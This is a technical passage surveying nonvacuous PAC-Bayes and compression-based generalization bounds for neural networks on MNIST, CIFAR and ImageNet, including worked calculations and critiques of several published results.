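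No single value of $\lambda$ suits every network, so Dziugaite and Roy fixed a list in advance, $\lambda_j = 0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for $j = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, in which neighbouring values differ by about 1%. They gave entry $j$ the fraction $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of $\delta$, and these fractions add up to 1. Choosing an entry near $j = 370$, where the optimization began, adds only about 12 nats.

The posterior is also Gaussian, with its own mean $w_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each weight, and the weights vary independently. Its KL divergence from the prior is

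$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i\left[\ln\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + (w_i - w_i^0)^2}{2\lambda} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

A weight adds to the penalty if its mean moves away from its starting value or its noise level drops below the prior's.

Starting from the SGD weights, they minimized

$$\text{average training loss of the noisy network} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \text{small terms}}{2(n-1)}}$$

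over all the means, all the standard deviations and $\lambda$. The number of errors changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so the first term uses the logistic loss, a smooth function that is never below the 0–1 loss. At each step the program draws one set of random weights from the current posterior and uses it to estimate the gradient. They ran 200,000 of these steps, compared with 11,000 in the original training.

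Dziugaite and Roy could not calculate the noisy network's exact training error because it is an average over infinitely many settings of the weights, so they estimated it from 150,000 networks drawn from the finished posterior. They used a Chernoff bound to allow for sampling error, which added only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. Then they rounded $\lambda$ to a value on the list and inverted the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound. The sampling step fails with probability at most 0.01 and the PAC-Bayes bound with probability at most 0.025, so the result holds with probability at least 96.5%.

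### The results

All six networks trained on true labels had error bounds far below 50%. To the authors' knowledge, these were the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Stochastic training error | Stochastic test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
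| 1 × 1200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

We can check the first row by hand. The small terms, for $\delta$ and for the choice of $\lambda$, come to about 27 nats if the final $\lambda$ was close to its starting value. The right-hand side of the kl bound is then

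$$\frac{5144 + 27}{54{,}999} \approx 0.0940.$$

The bound is the value of $p$ above 2.8% at which $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\,\|\,p)$ equals 0.0940. At $p = 0.161$ the two terms of the kl function are $-0.0490$ and $0.1430$, which sum to 0.0940, so the bound is 16.1%. The square-root form would give 24.5%.

A KL divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, or less than a kilobyte for 471,000 weights. The bound is still nearly five times the stochastic network's test error, partly because the noise causes some training errors. With the same KL divergence and no training errors, the bound would be 9.0%.

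The penalty grows slowly with the size of the network. A network with two layers of 1,200 units has about seven times as many weights as one with two layers of 300, but its KL divergence is only about 50% larger. The bound still gets somewhat worse with size while the test error stays almost the same, so the bound does not explain why larger networks do just as well.

The method fails on random labels, as it should. The 135.2% figure is the square-root penalty alone, without the training error. A perfect optimizer could have obtained a bound slightly above 50% by returning to the prior, where the training error is near 50% and the KL divergence is almost zero. Instead, the optimization ended with a posterior that still fitted most of the random labels. Its KL divergence is more than five times the 38,000 nats needed to write those labels out, so a Gaussian posterior can be a very inefficient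 description of what a network has memorized.

### Flat minima and the precision of weights

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the weights can move some distance in most directions without raising the loss much, and sharp if small changes ruin the fit. Researchers in the 1990s connected flatness to description length, because each weight at a flat minimum can be written with a few digits instead of the many needed at a sharp one.

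Once a weight's posterior is much narrower than its prior, halving $\sigma_i$ adds about $\ln 2$ nats, or one bit, to the KL divergence. This matches the one extra binary digit needed to specify the weight twice as precisely. The KL divergence also grows with the distance from the starting weights $w^0$, so a very flat minimum far from $w^0$ can still have a poor bound.

Dziugaite and Roy worked from the hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only if a relatively large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them. They cite experiments by Nitish Keskar and colleagues in which large-batch training tended to end in sharper minima and generalize worse than small-batch training. Their own results show that such a volume exists near the SGD solution for these networks on this task, but not that flatness causes the low test error. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether SGD necessarily leads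 to this structure, and suspect that it may require a task in which the best possible error rate is close to zero.

### The bound covers a different network

The 16.1% guarantee is for the stochastic network, whose mean weights are no longer the SGD weights. The original SGD network has a test error of 1.8%, but this calculation gives no bound for it. Moving the means was necessary to get bounds this tight.

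Dziugaite and Roy measured how far the posterior means had moved from the SGD weights, in units of each weight's noise level. For every network trained on true labels, the SGD weights were closer to the posterior's centre than any of 10,000 networks drawn from the posterior. This is a weak test, because with 471,000 independent weights almost all draws lie at nearly the same distance from the centre. SGD weights that were off by 0.99 standard deviations in every coordinate would also have passed. Even a very small distance would not have extended the guarantee to the SGD network, because the theorem bounds only the average error of networks drawn from the posterior.

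The bound also implies some weaker statements about fixed predictors. If the average error is at most 16.1%, then at most half of the networks drawn from the posterior can have an error above 32.2%. A majority vote over the whole posterior also has an error of at most 32.2%, because at least half of the networks are wrong whenever the vote is wrong. An error of 32.2% is better than guessing, but neither statement applies to the network that SGD produced.

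A more direct way to remove the noise uses margins. If the network's score for its chosen label on an image exceeds the score for the other label by more than the noise could change, the noisy and noiseless networks give the same answer. Counting low-margin training images as errors then converts a bound for the noisy network into a bound for the noiseless one. Limiting the effect of the noise is difficult because each layer can amplify the disturbance from the layer before. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues took this approach in 2018, but their penalty contained the product of spectral norms that makes many other bounds vacuous for deep networks. Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj published nonvacuous bounds in 2022 for shallow networks with fixed weights. Bounds based on compressed size avoid the problem because they apply to one fixed model.

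### Slack from symmetries

Many settings of the weights compute the same function, but the KL divergence treats them as different. For example, the 600 units of a hidden layer can appear in any order, which gives $600!$ equivalent networks. A prior centred on zero gives all these orderings the same probability. Concentrating the posterior on one of them therefore increases the KL divergence without changing any prediction. Spreading the posterior evenly over all the orderings would reduce the divergence by at most $\ln 600!$, or about 3,240 nats.

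Dziugaite and Roy proved that accounting for a network's symmetries can reduce the KL term by at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries, but they found no practical way to calculate the actual reduction. Centring the prior on the random starting weights avoids much of the increase in the KL term that comes from ignoring symmetries, because those weights already distinguish one unit from another and training probably does not reshuffle the units. Dziugaite and Roy suspected that accounting for symmetries might still make the bounds substantially smaller, especially for the larger networks, which have more symmetries.

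Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) have a further symmetry. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply all the weights entering a ReLU by 10 and divide all the weights leaving it by 10, the network computes the same function. But the KL divergence changes, and extreme scaling factors can make it as large as we like. The rescaling also changes how much noise each weight tolerates, so flatness measured weight by weight depends partly on which of these equivalent sets of weights we use.

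In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) look for the rescaling that minimizes the KL divergence. Their algorithm adjusts one hidden unit at a time, using an exact formula for the best factor given the current factors of its neighbours. They prove that for Gaussian priors centred on zero, repeating these updates leads to the single best set of factors. They tested the method on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million. The KL divergence typically fell by a factor of about four and the bound by a factor of about two, as expected when the penalty grows with the square root of the divergence. Some vacuous bounds became nonvacuous, but only by the looser standard of a value below 1.

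These gains may not carry over to the 2017 bounds. Rouchouse and colleagues centred their priors on zero and used the same noise level for every weight, whereas Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the starting weights and optimized each noise level separately. The experiments do not show how much rescaling would help with those improvements. The method also achieves only part of the possible reduction in the penalty. The ideal penalty would compare distributions over functions instead of weights, but nobody knows how to compute it for networks like these.

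### A prior over data distributions

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, claims much lower bounds: 8.8% to 9.4% for three convolutional networks on ten-class MNIST, the largest with 4.2 million weights. The method puts the prior on possible sources of data instead of on weights, using a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over such sources. Training a network on each possible source turns this into a prior over networks, and updating the process on the real data gives the posterior. Applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between the posterior and prior over networks is at most the divergence between the posterior and prior over sources, which does not involve the number of weights.

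That much is correct, but the proof appears to fail at the next step. Vashishtha divides the space of images into 256 cells and computes the divergence between the cell probabilities, not the full divergence between the distributions over sources. Grouping into cells can only reduce a KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full divergence, and the theorem needs an upper bound. If the prior's base distribution is continuous, the full divergence is infinite, because a source drawn from the posterior almost surely gives the exact training examples positive probability, while a source drawn from the prior almost surely gives them zero probability.

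The reported numbers have the same problem, because each of the six networks' bounds is its training error plus 8.70 percentage points. This penalty depends on how many images fall in each cell, not on their labels or the trained network. A network that had memorized random labels would therefore get a bound of about 8.7%, even though its true error rate would be 90%.

The paper also exaggerates the advantage over earlier methods. It contrasts its results with a weight-space bound of 946.8% for the largest network, but that calculation centres the prior on zero, uses the same noise level for every weight, and does not optimize the bound. Dziugaite and Roy had already reached 22.3% in 2017 for a network with 2.4 million weights, though on the easier two-class version of MNIST. The paper lists their approach as requiring a split of the training data, but they used all 55,000 images for the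 bound, and fitting a prior on part of the data is a separate technique.

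## Is a bound still informative when its prior has seen data?

Fitting the prior on data that the bound leaves out can bring it much closer to the posterior. To do this, we split the training sample into two parts, A and B, train a network on A, and centre the prior on its weights. If B contains $m$ examples, the kl form of the theorem (with a slightly smaller logarithm due to Andreas Maurer) becomes

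$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_B(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_A) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{m}.$$

The posterior $Q$ may depend on the whole sample, but the empirical risk $\hat R_B$ counts only errors on B.

If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, the KL divergence is $\|w_Q - w_A\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $w_Q$ is the centre of the posterior and $w_A$ is the centre of the prior. When the prior is centred on the random starting weights, $\|w_Q - w_A\|$ is the whole distance that training moves the weights. Centring the prior on an already trained network removes most of that distance, but the data used to train that network no longer count towards $m$, the number of examples in the bound. Using half the data for the prior halves $m$ and so doubles what each nat of KL divergence adds to the bound, which means the split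 tightens the bound only if the KL divergence falls by more than half.

In practice the KL divergence falls much further. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 600 units on ten-class MNIST. The KL divergence was about 8,300 nats with a prior centred on random weights, and no more than about 60 with a prior fitted on half the images.

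### Better than the best fixed prior

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, show that a prior fitted to data can give a tighter bound than even the best prior chosen without seeing the sample. Suppose someone knew the data distribution exactly, but not which sample would be drawn. For bounds that are linear in the KL divergence, like Catoni's, the best prior on average would be the posterior averaged over all possible samples, called the oracle prior. With this prior, the expected KL divergence is the mutual information between the weights and the sample, which measures how strongly the weights depend on the particular examples drawn.

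The bound depends on this information divided by the number of examples. Moving some examples to the prior can lower that ratio only if those examples influence the weights more, on average, than the rest.

Dziugaite and colleagues construct a case in which a linear classifier is trained on 100 examples with a learning rate that shrinks as $1/t$, so the first few examples contribute most of the noise in the final weights. The oracle prior gives an expected bound above 1. A prior that also depends on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 0.15.

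They found a similar pattern in real networks trained by SGD. They trained one network on all the data and another on only a fraction, with the same starting weights and the same first batches. The final weights were much closer together than those from two independent runs usually are, which suggests that most of the variability in SGD arises early in training. They also used extra data to approximate the oracle prior, but this did not reduce the distance once the prior had 40% of the training set.

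### Certificates and test errors

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call the final value of the bound a risk certificate. They trained the prior's centre with ordinary methods plus dropout, started the posterior there, and then minimized a PAC-Bayes objective over the posterior's means and standard deviations. The table shows the run with the lowest certificate in each setting. The final test errors are for stochastic networks, while the prior's test error is for the single network at its centre.

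| Task and network | Prior's share of data | Prior's test error | Final test error | Published certificate | Recalculated certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0% | 87.9% | 9.2% | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0% | 94.8% | 5.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
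| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 17.7% |

The published certificates for fitted priors appear to be slightly too low. They match the kl formula only if $m$ is the size of the full training set (60,000 images for MNIST or 50,000 for CIFAR-10), but $m$ should be the number of images withheld from the prior. In the last row, only 15,000 images were withheld, so the formula gives at least 16.8% even if the KL divergence is zero. The last column uses the correct $m$ with the paper's rounded errors and KL values, so its final digit is approximate. The corrections raise the certificates by at most about one percentage point, and the fitted priors still give far better certificates than the random ones.

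Dziugaite and colleagues obtained similar results. For the same fully connected architecture on MNIST, a prior centred on random weights gave a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%, while a prior fitted on 70% of the data gave a test error of 2.2% and a bound of 3.1%. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, their best stochastic network had a test error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, compared with a test error of about 16% from ordinary training. The bounds and test errors kept improving until the prior was fitted on around 90% of the data.

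These experiments also cast doubt on an earlier result. In 2019 Rivasplata and colleagues reported a 2.3% bound on MNIST for this architecture with a prior centred on random weights. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after corresponding with Rivasplata's group. Their own bound was 30.3%, close to the 31.6% in the table, which comes from a later paper that Rivasplata co-wrote.

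In the runs above, the optimizer could move the posterior to improve the bound. Dziugaite and colleagues also tested a posterior that stayed centred on the weights SGD found using all the data, and their best bound on MNIST was then about 11%. Training to a lower error loosened the bound, because the extra steps moved the weights in directions the prior did not predict.

### A private prior fitted on all the data

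Splitting the sample is not the only way to fit a prior. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, allow the prior to use every example, provided that no single example affects it much. A randomized algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. If such an algorithm chooses the prior $P(S)$ from the whole sample $S$ of $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$,

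$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P(S)) + \ln(4\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last two terms account for using the data twice. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, they add about 0.0056 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 0.51 when $\varepsilon = 1$. At zero training error, the 0.51 alone puts the error bound near 40%. The prior must therefore be very private, which limits how well it can fit the data.

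Drawing the prior's centre from a Gibbs posterior proportional to $\exp(-\tau\hat R)$ makes the choice $\varepsilon$-differentially private, with $\varepsilon = 2\tau\Delta/n$ for a loss of range $\Delta$. A larger $\tau$ fits the data better but increases the privacy penalty in the bound. Nobody can sample exactly from this distribution for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of SGD with added noise. They proved that an approximate sample is good enough if its distribution is close to the exact one, but they had to assume that their runs came close. None of the bounds fell below the measured test error, but this supports the assumption only weakly, because a loose bound could stay above the test error even if the runs had not converged.

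On MNIST, they fitted the prior with $\tau = 1{,}000$, at a penalty of about one percentage point, and then trained posteriors with larger values of $\tau$. The test error was 12% and the bound 21% at $\tau = 3{,}000$, 7% and 35% at 30,000, and 6% and 65% at 100,000. With the same architecture, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the data and obtained a 2% test error and a bound of about 3%.

### When the prior does nearly all the learning

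In every row of the table with a fitted prior, the final test error is almost the same as the prior's. The prior had already learned nearly everything, and the posterior stayed close to it. We could therefore skip the posterior and use B as an ordinary hold-out set for the prior network. If that network has the same error rate on B as on the test set, a Chernoff hold-out bound at the same confidence level is 1.2% for the convolutional MNIST network and 15.7% for the CIFAR-10 network with a 70% prior, both lower than the certificates.

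Lotfi and colleagues made this objection in 2022, after finding the same effect with their own method, which encodes the difference between the prior network and the final one in as few bits as possible. When they tuned the method to get the lowest bound, the KL divergence fell to zero or nearly zero, especially when the prior had a large share of the data. The result was essentially Hoeffding's inequality applied to a validation set:

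$$R(h_A) \le \hat R_B(h_A) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(Dm/\delta)+2}{2m-1}},$$

where $h_A$ is the network trained on A and $D$ is its number of weights. On CIFAR-10 they also applied a plain Hoeffding bound to a prior network trained on only a small fraction of the data. It was competitive with earlier bounds that used fitted priors, and better than some of them.

Some researchers conclude that a bound whose prior has seen data explains only the step from the prior to the posterior. A KL divergence of 60 nats shows that the second stage of training changed little, but not why a network trained on 30,000 digits can classify 30,000 others. The first stage, which produces the prior, could have yielded a network of any complexity without increasing the penalty.

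The two kinds of prior also differ when used to compress the training labels. If the prior is fixed before seeing any data and the KL divergence is small enough, a sender can transmit the labels by describing the model and then its mistakes, using fewer bits than listing the labels would take. With a fitted prior, the receiver must already have the network trained on A, and the bound does not count the bits needed to describe that network.

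### Hold-out bounds on small samples

Holding out a few thousand of 60,000 images barely hurts the trained model. PAC-Bayes bounds should be most useful when data are scarce, because withholding examples then makes the model noticeably worse. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) tested this with samples of roughly 30 to 60 examples.

They compared PAC-Bayes bounds with two hold-out bounds. The binomial tail bound is the largest error rate at which the observed number of mistakes or fewer would have probability at least $\delta$. It is the tightest possible hold-out bound for the 0–1 loss, and the Chernoff bound is a simpler, looser approximation. If the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes bound becomes the Chernoff bound with an extra $\ln(2\sqrt{m})/m$ on the right-hand side.

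This term is negligible for 30,000 examples but not for 30. Suppose a model fixed in advance makes one mistake on 30 examples, and $\delta = 0.05$. The binomial tail bound on its error rate is 14.9%, the Chernoff bound is 17.7%, and the PAC-Bayes bound is 25.1%, even though the KL divergence is zero. A PAC-Bayes bound can match the other two only if the benefit of training on every example makes up this difference.

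Foong and colleagues generated many artificial classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs. They used some of these tasks to train the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound to make the bound as tight as possible. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound, but the binomial tail bound still gave better guarantees. The tasks are very simple, but the test favored PAC-Bayes, since a user with a single small dataset could not tune the prior this way.

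They also proved a limit on the standard proof, which can give different bounds depending on which convex function compares the empirical and true risks. No function chosen in advance can give a tighter bound, on average, than the kl bound with its extra logarithmic term removed. Beating the binomial tail bound would therefore probably require a new proof technique.

### Certification or explanation

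Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues defend fitted priors as a step towards "self-certified learning", in which the same dataset is used to train a model and certify it. Unlike a hold-out bound, their certificate covers a network that may have learned from every example. The guarantee is valid however much of the learning took place in the prior. They also used certificates to choose training settings without a validation set. Across more than 600 runs on a reduced version of MNIST, lower certificates went with lower test errors. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) found consistently tight certificates across six classification datasets.

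This defence is correct, but the extra training brought little benefit in most of their experiments. The clearest gain was for a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with a prior fitted on half the data. One training objective reduced the error from 25.2% to 23.1%, but it moved the network far enough from the prior to weaken the guarantee, and the published certificate was 37.3%. Another objective left the error at 25.4% and had a published certificate of 29.0%.

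Fitted priors are therefore mainly useful for certification when examples are too scarce to set aside. Otherwise, a hold-out bound is simpler and usually tighter. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that someone with extra data who wants only the tightest bound should train on most of it and hold out a small part. But they argue that a hold-out bound only certifies that a network generalizes, while a fitted prior can help explain why by showing how well early training predicts the final weights. Their SGD experiments found this kind of stability, but they don't explain why the network was already good after training on part of the data.

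Bounds are much looser when the prior is chosen without any data, because they must then account for everything the network learned. On CIFAR-10, the best error bound that Lotfi and colleagues obtained was 16.6% with a prior fitted to data and 58.2% with a prior chosen without data. On ImageNet, the figures were 40.9% and 93.5%. The weaker bounds are more relevant to why networks generalize, because they require a short description of the whole trained network, not just of the changes made after the prior was fitted.

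## How does compressing an image classifier yield a bound?

A network's raw weights are far too long a description to give a useful bound. At 32 bits each, the weights of the 600-unit MNIST network take about 15 million bits. Compression methods look for a network that makes nearly the same predictions but has a much shorter description.

### Replacing a network with a simpler one

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, start with a trained classifier $f$ and look for a simpler classifier $g$. Suppose $g$ has $q$ adjustable numbers with $r$ possible values each, and its scores differ from those of $f$ by at most $\gamma$ on every training image. Then with high probability

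$$R(g) \le \hat R_\gamma(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the fraction of training images on which $f$ fails to score the correct label more than $\gamma$ above every other label. The second term is the union bound over the $r^q$ possible versions of $g$.

Such a $g$ can exist because trained networks damp noise. Arora and colleagues injected Gaussian noise into single layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise started at 10% of the length of the layer's input and shrank rapidly, relative to the signal, as it passed through the higher layers. They measure this stability with the layer cushion, the largest $\mu_i$ for which

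$$\mu_i\,\|A^i\|_F\,\|x\| \le \|A^i x\|$$

holds for every training image. Here $A^i$ is the layer's weight matrix, $x$ is the layer's input, and $\|A^i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A large cushion means that the layer passes on real inputs much more strongly than random noise.

To compress a layer, they draw $k$ random matrices $M_j$ with entries of $+1$ or $-1$ before seeing any training data. They keep only the $k$ inner products $\langle A, M_j\rangle$ and rebuild the layer as

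$$\hat A = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle A, M_j\rangle M_j.$$

The random matrices add nothing to the penalty because they do not depend on the data. The error in $\hat A$ behaves much like Gaussian noise, so later layers damp it. Larger cushions allow a smaller $k$.

Arora and colleagues' formula assigns about 23,000 effective parameters to layer 12 of VGG-19, which has 2.4 million weights. But it assigns 3.5 million to layer 6, which has only 590,000 weights. The layer 6 figure is about 70 times the number of training images, so the bound is vacuous even before including constants, logarithms and a factor for depth. The earlier norm-based bounds they evaluated were many orders of magnitude worse.

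The formula's value depends on the labels used in training. An AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels had larger layer cushions than one trained with shuffled labels, and its validation accuracy was 77%, compared with 10% for the network trained on shuffled labels.

### Pruning, quantizing and encoding

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) obtained the first nonvacuous bound for ImageNet in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, using ordinary compression software instead of a formula for compressibility. To compress a trained network, they pruned it by setting most weights to zero, quantized the remaining weights to a short list of values called a codebook, and encoded the result as a file. They then used the file's length in the Occam bound.

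The MNIST experiment used LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 431,000 weights, and pruned all but 1.5% of them. At 4 bits each, the roughly 6,500 remaining weights take up 3.2 KiB (a KiB is 8,192 bits). The whole file is 8.1 KiB, so more than half of it stores the codebooks and the positions of the remaining weights.

They then reduce the penalty by using the network's remaining tolerance for noise. For each prediction, they add fresh Gaussian noise to the surviving weights, with a standard deviation of 5% of the range of weights in the filter. The prior is a mixture of Gaussians centred on the networks that the code can describe. If the noise makes neighbouring codebook values hard to tell apart, the KL divergence is smaller than the file length, for the same reason that a sender recovers bits when several models are equally good. This saves 1.88 KiB, leaving an effective size of 6.23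 KiB. For a network with no training errors, that would lower the bound from about 54% to 45%. The published bound is 46%.

ImageNet is much harder. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, compresses to 0.47 MiB, which gives a plain Occam bound of 98.6%. Zhou and colleagues got a tighter bound with a small version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones.

| Task | Compressed size | Saved through noise | Effective size | Error bound | Guessing |
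|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.1 KiB | 1.88 KiB | 6.23 KiB | 46% | 90% |
| ImageNet, best guess | 452 KiB | 102 KiB | 350 KiB | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, best five guesses | 452 KiB | 102 KiB | 350 KiB | 89% | 99.5% |

The pruned MobileNet's validation error was 40%, so the 96.5% bound is very loose. It is still better than random guessing, which no earlier bound for ImageNet had achieved. Zhou and colleagues estimated that an effective size of about 30 KiB would give a sharp bound for an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy.

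### Training in a random subspace

Recording which weights survived pruning takes many bits. Lotfi and colleagues avoid this by never letting the weights vary independently. They write all $D$ weights of the network as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $w$ is a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. Training changes only $w$. A decoder can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a random seed fixed in advance, so the file needs to contain only $w$.

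The idea comes from Chunyuan Li and colleagues' *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), which trained networks in random subspaces of increasing dimension and called the dimension at which solutions first appeared the intrinsic dimension of the problem. It can be far below the number of weights because an overparameterized network has many solutions. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost always miss a given curve, but a random plane often crosses it. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) formally defines the intrinsic dimension as $k$ if the solutions form a set of dimension $p-k$ in a space of $p$ weights.

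A dense matrix $P$ takes a lot of memory and computation for large networks. With 500,000 weights and 3,500 dimensions, it would have 1.75 billion entries. Lotfi and colleagues instead build $P$ from two much smaller random matrices using a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. This worked as well as a dense matrix and was orders of magnitude faster. When training from scratch, they add a second random matrix that acts only on the normalization parameters and the final layer, because these parameters affect accuracy more than their number would suggest.

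After training $w$, they round each entry to one of $L$ levels, often seven, and continue training for 30 passes through the data. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they use the straight-through estimator, which treats each rounded entry as if it were the unrounded one when computing gradients. During this training, they also adjust the levels to minimize the loss.

Arithmetic coding then turns the rounded entries into bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it for each entry, in proportion to how common that entry's level is. The final interval identifies the whole sequence, and naming a point inside it takes about as many bits as the sum of $\log_2(1/p)$ over the entries, where $p$ is the frequency of each entry's level. An entry whose level occurs 90% of the time therefore takes only 0.15 bits, whereas a code that handles entries one at a time must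 use at least one bit. The file must also contain the levels, at 16 bits each, and their frequencies, so its total length is at most

$$\lceil d\,H(p)\rceil + L\,(16 + \lceil\log_2 d\rceil) + 2 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(p)$ is the average of $\log_2(1/p)$. The best CIFAR-10 bound used 3,500 dimensions and seven levels. Even if all seven levels were equally common, the file would take at most 10,024 bits, or 1.2 KB.

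The researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, so the file must also record that choice. Recording it takes 10 bits, because their full list has 720 combinations of 4 learning rates, 18 dimensions, 5 options for the number of levels and 2 ways of initializing the levels. They computed Catoni's bound for the combinations they tried and kept the lowest. More dimensions reduce the training error but lengthen the file, so the best dimension depends on the task: 1,000 for MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

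The subspace accounts for most of the improvement over pruning. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the other steps, the MNIST bound rose from 11.6% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-10, they could prune only about half the weights before accuracy dropped significantly, leaving a 57.8 KB file and a bound of 100%.

### How close the bounds come to the test error

Lotfi and colleagues' tables list no test errors for the compressed networks, but we can approximate the training errors from the bound and the compressed size using the kl formula. The last column below gives a more conventional network's error on held-out images. For MNIST this is the convolutional network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained on half the data, for CIFAR-10 Arora and colleagues' VGG-19, and for ImageNet Zhou and colleagues' pruned MobileNet.

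| Task | Zhou and colleagues' bound | Lotfi and colleagues' bound | Compressed size | Implied training error | Conventional network's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 0.38 KB | 4% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 1.2 KB | 32% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 4.1 KB | 63% | – |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 46.3 KB | 73% | 40% |

(Zhou and colleagues reported no bounds for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The 100% entries are the values that Lotfi and colleagues list for that method. Their text also gives 94.1% for ImageNet, where their tables have 93.5%.)

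The four newer bounds beat guessing, although the CIFAR-100 bound does by only 4.4 percentage points. All four also cover a single network with fixed weights. Lotfi and colleagues dropped the noise adjustment because calculating it requires every codebook entry to have a code of the same length, which is not true of arithmetic coding.

Much of the looseness comes from the compressed networks' implied training errors. VGG-19 fits the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but its compressed version misclassifies about a third of them. A network of the same compressed size with no training errors would have a bound of about 13%. The compressed ImageNet network is not far above the 30 KiB that Zhou and colleagues had hoped for, but at that size it misclassifies nearly three quarters of its training images. These networks are small enough to give nonvacuous bounds mainly because they were compressed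 at a large loss of accuracy.

### Starting from another dataset

Lotfi and colleagues also replaced the random starting point $\theta_0$ with a network trained on a different dataset. The bound remains valid because this starting point does not depend on the sample used to compute the bound. SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, and FashionMNIST contains small images of clothing.

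| Task | Pre-training data | Bound from scratch | Bound with transfer | Size from scratch | Size with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 11.6% | 9.0% | 0.4 KB | 0.4 KB |
| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 32.8% | 28.2% | 0.8 KB | 0.9 KB |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 36.1% | 29.1% | 1.3 KB | 1.4 KB |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 58.2% | 35.1% | 1.2 KB | 1.0 KB |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 94.6% | 81.3% | 4.1 KB | 2.8 KB |

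The compressed size hardly changes except on CIFAR-100, so most of the gain on the other datasets comes from a better fit. On CIFAR-10, the implied training error falls from about 32% to 14%. The architecture could explain part of this drop, because the networks pre-trained on ImageNet were larger than the ones trained from scratch. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, where the pre-trained and from-scratch networks had the same architecture, the improvement is only a few points.

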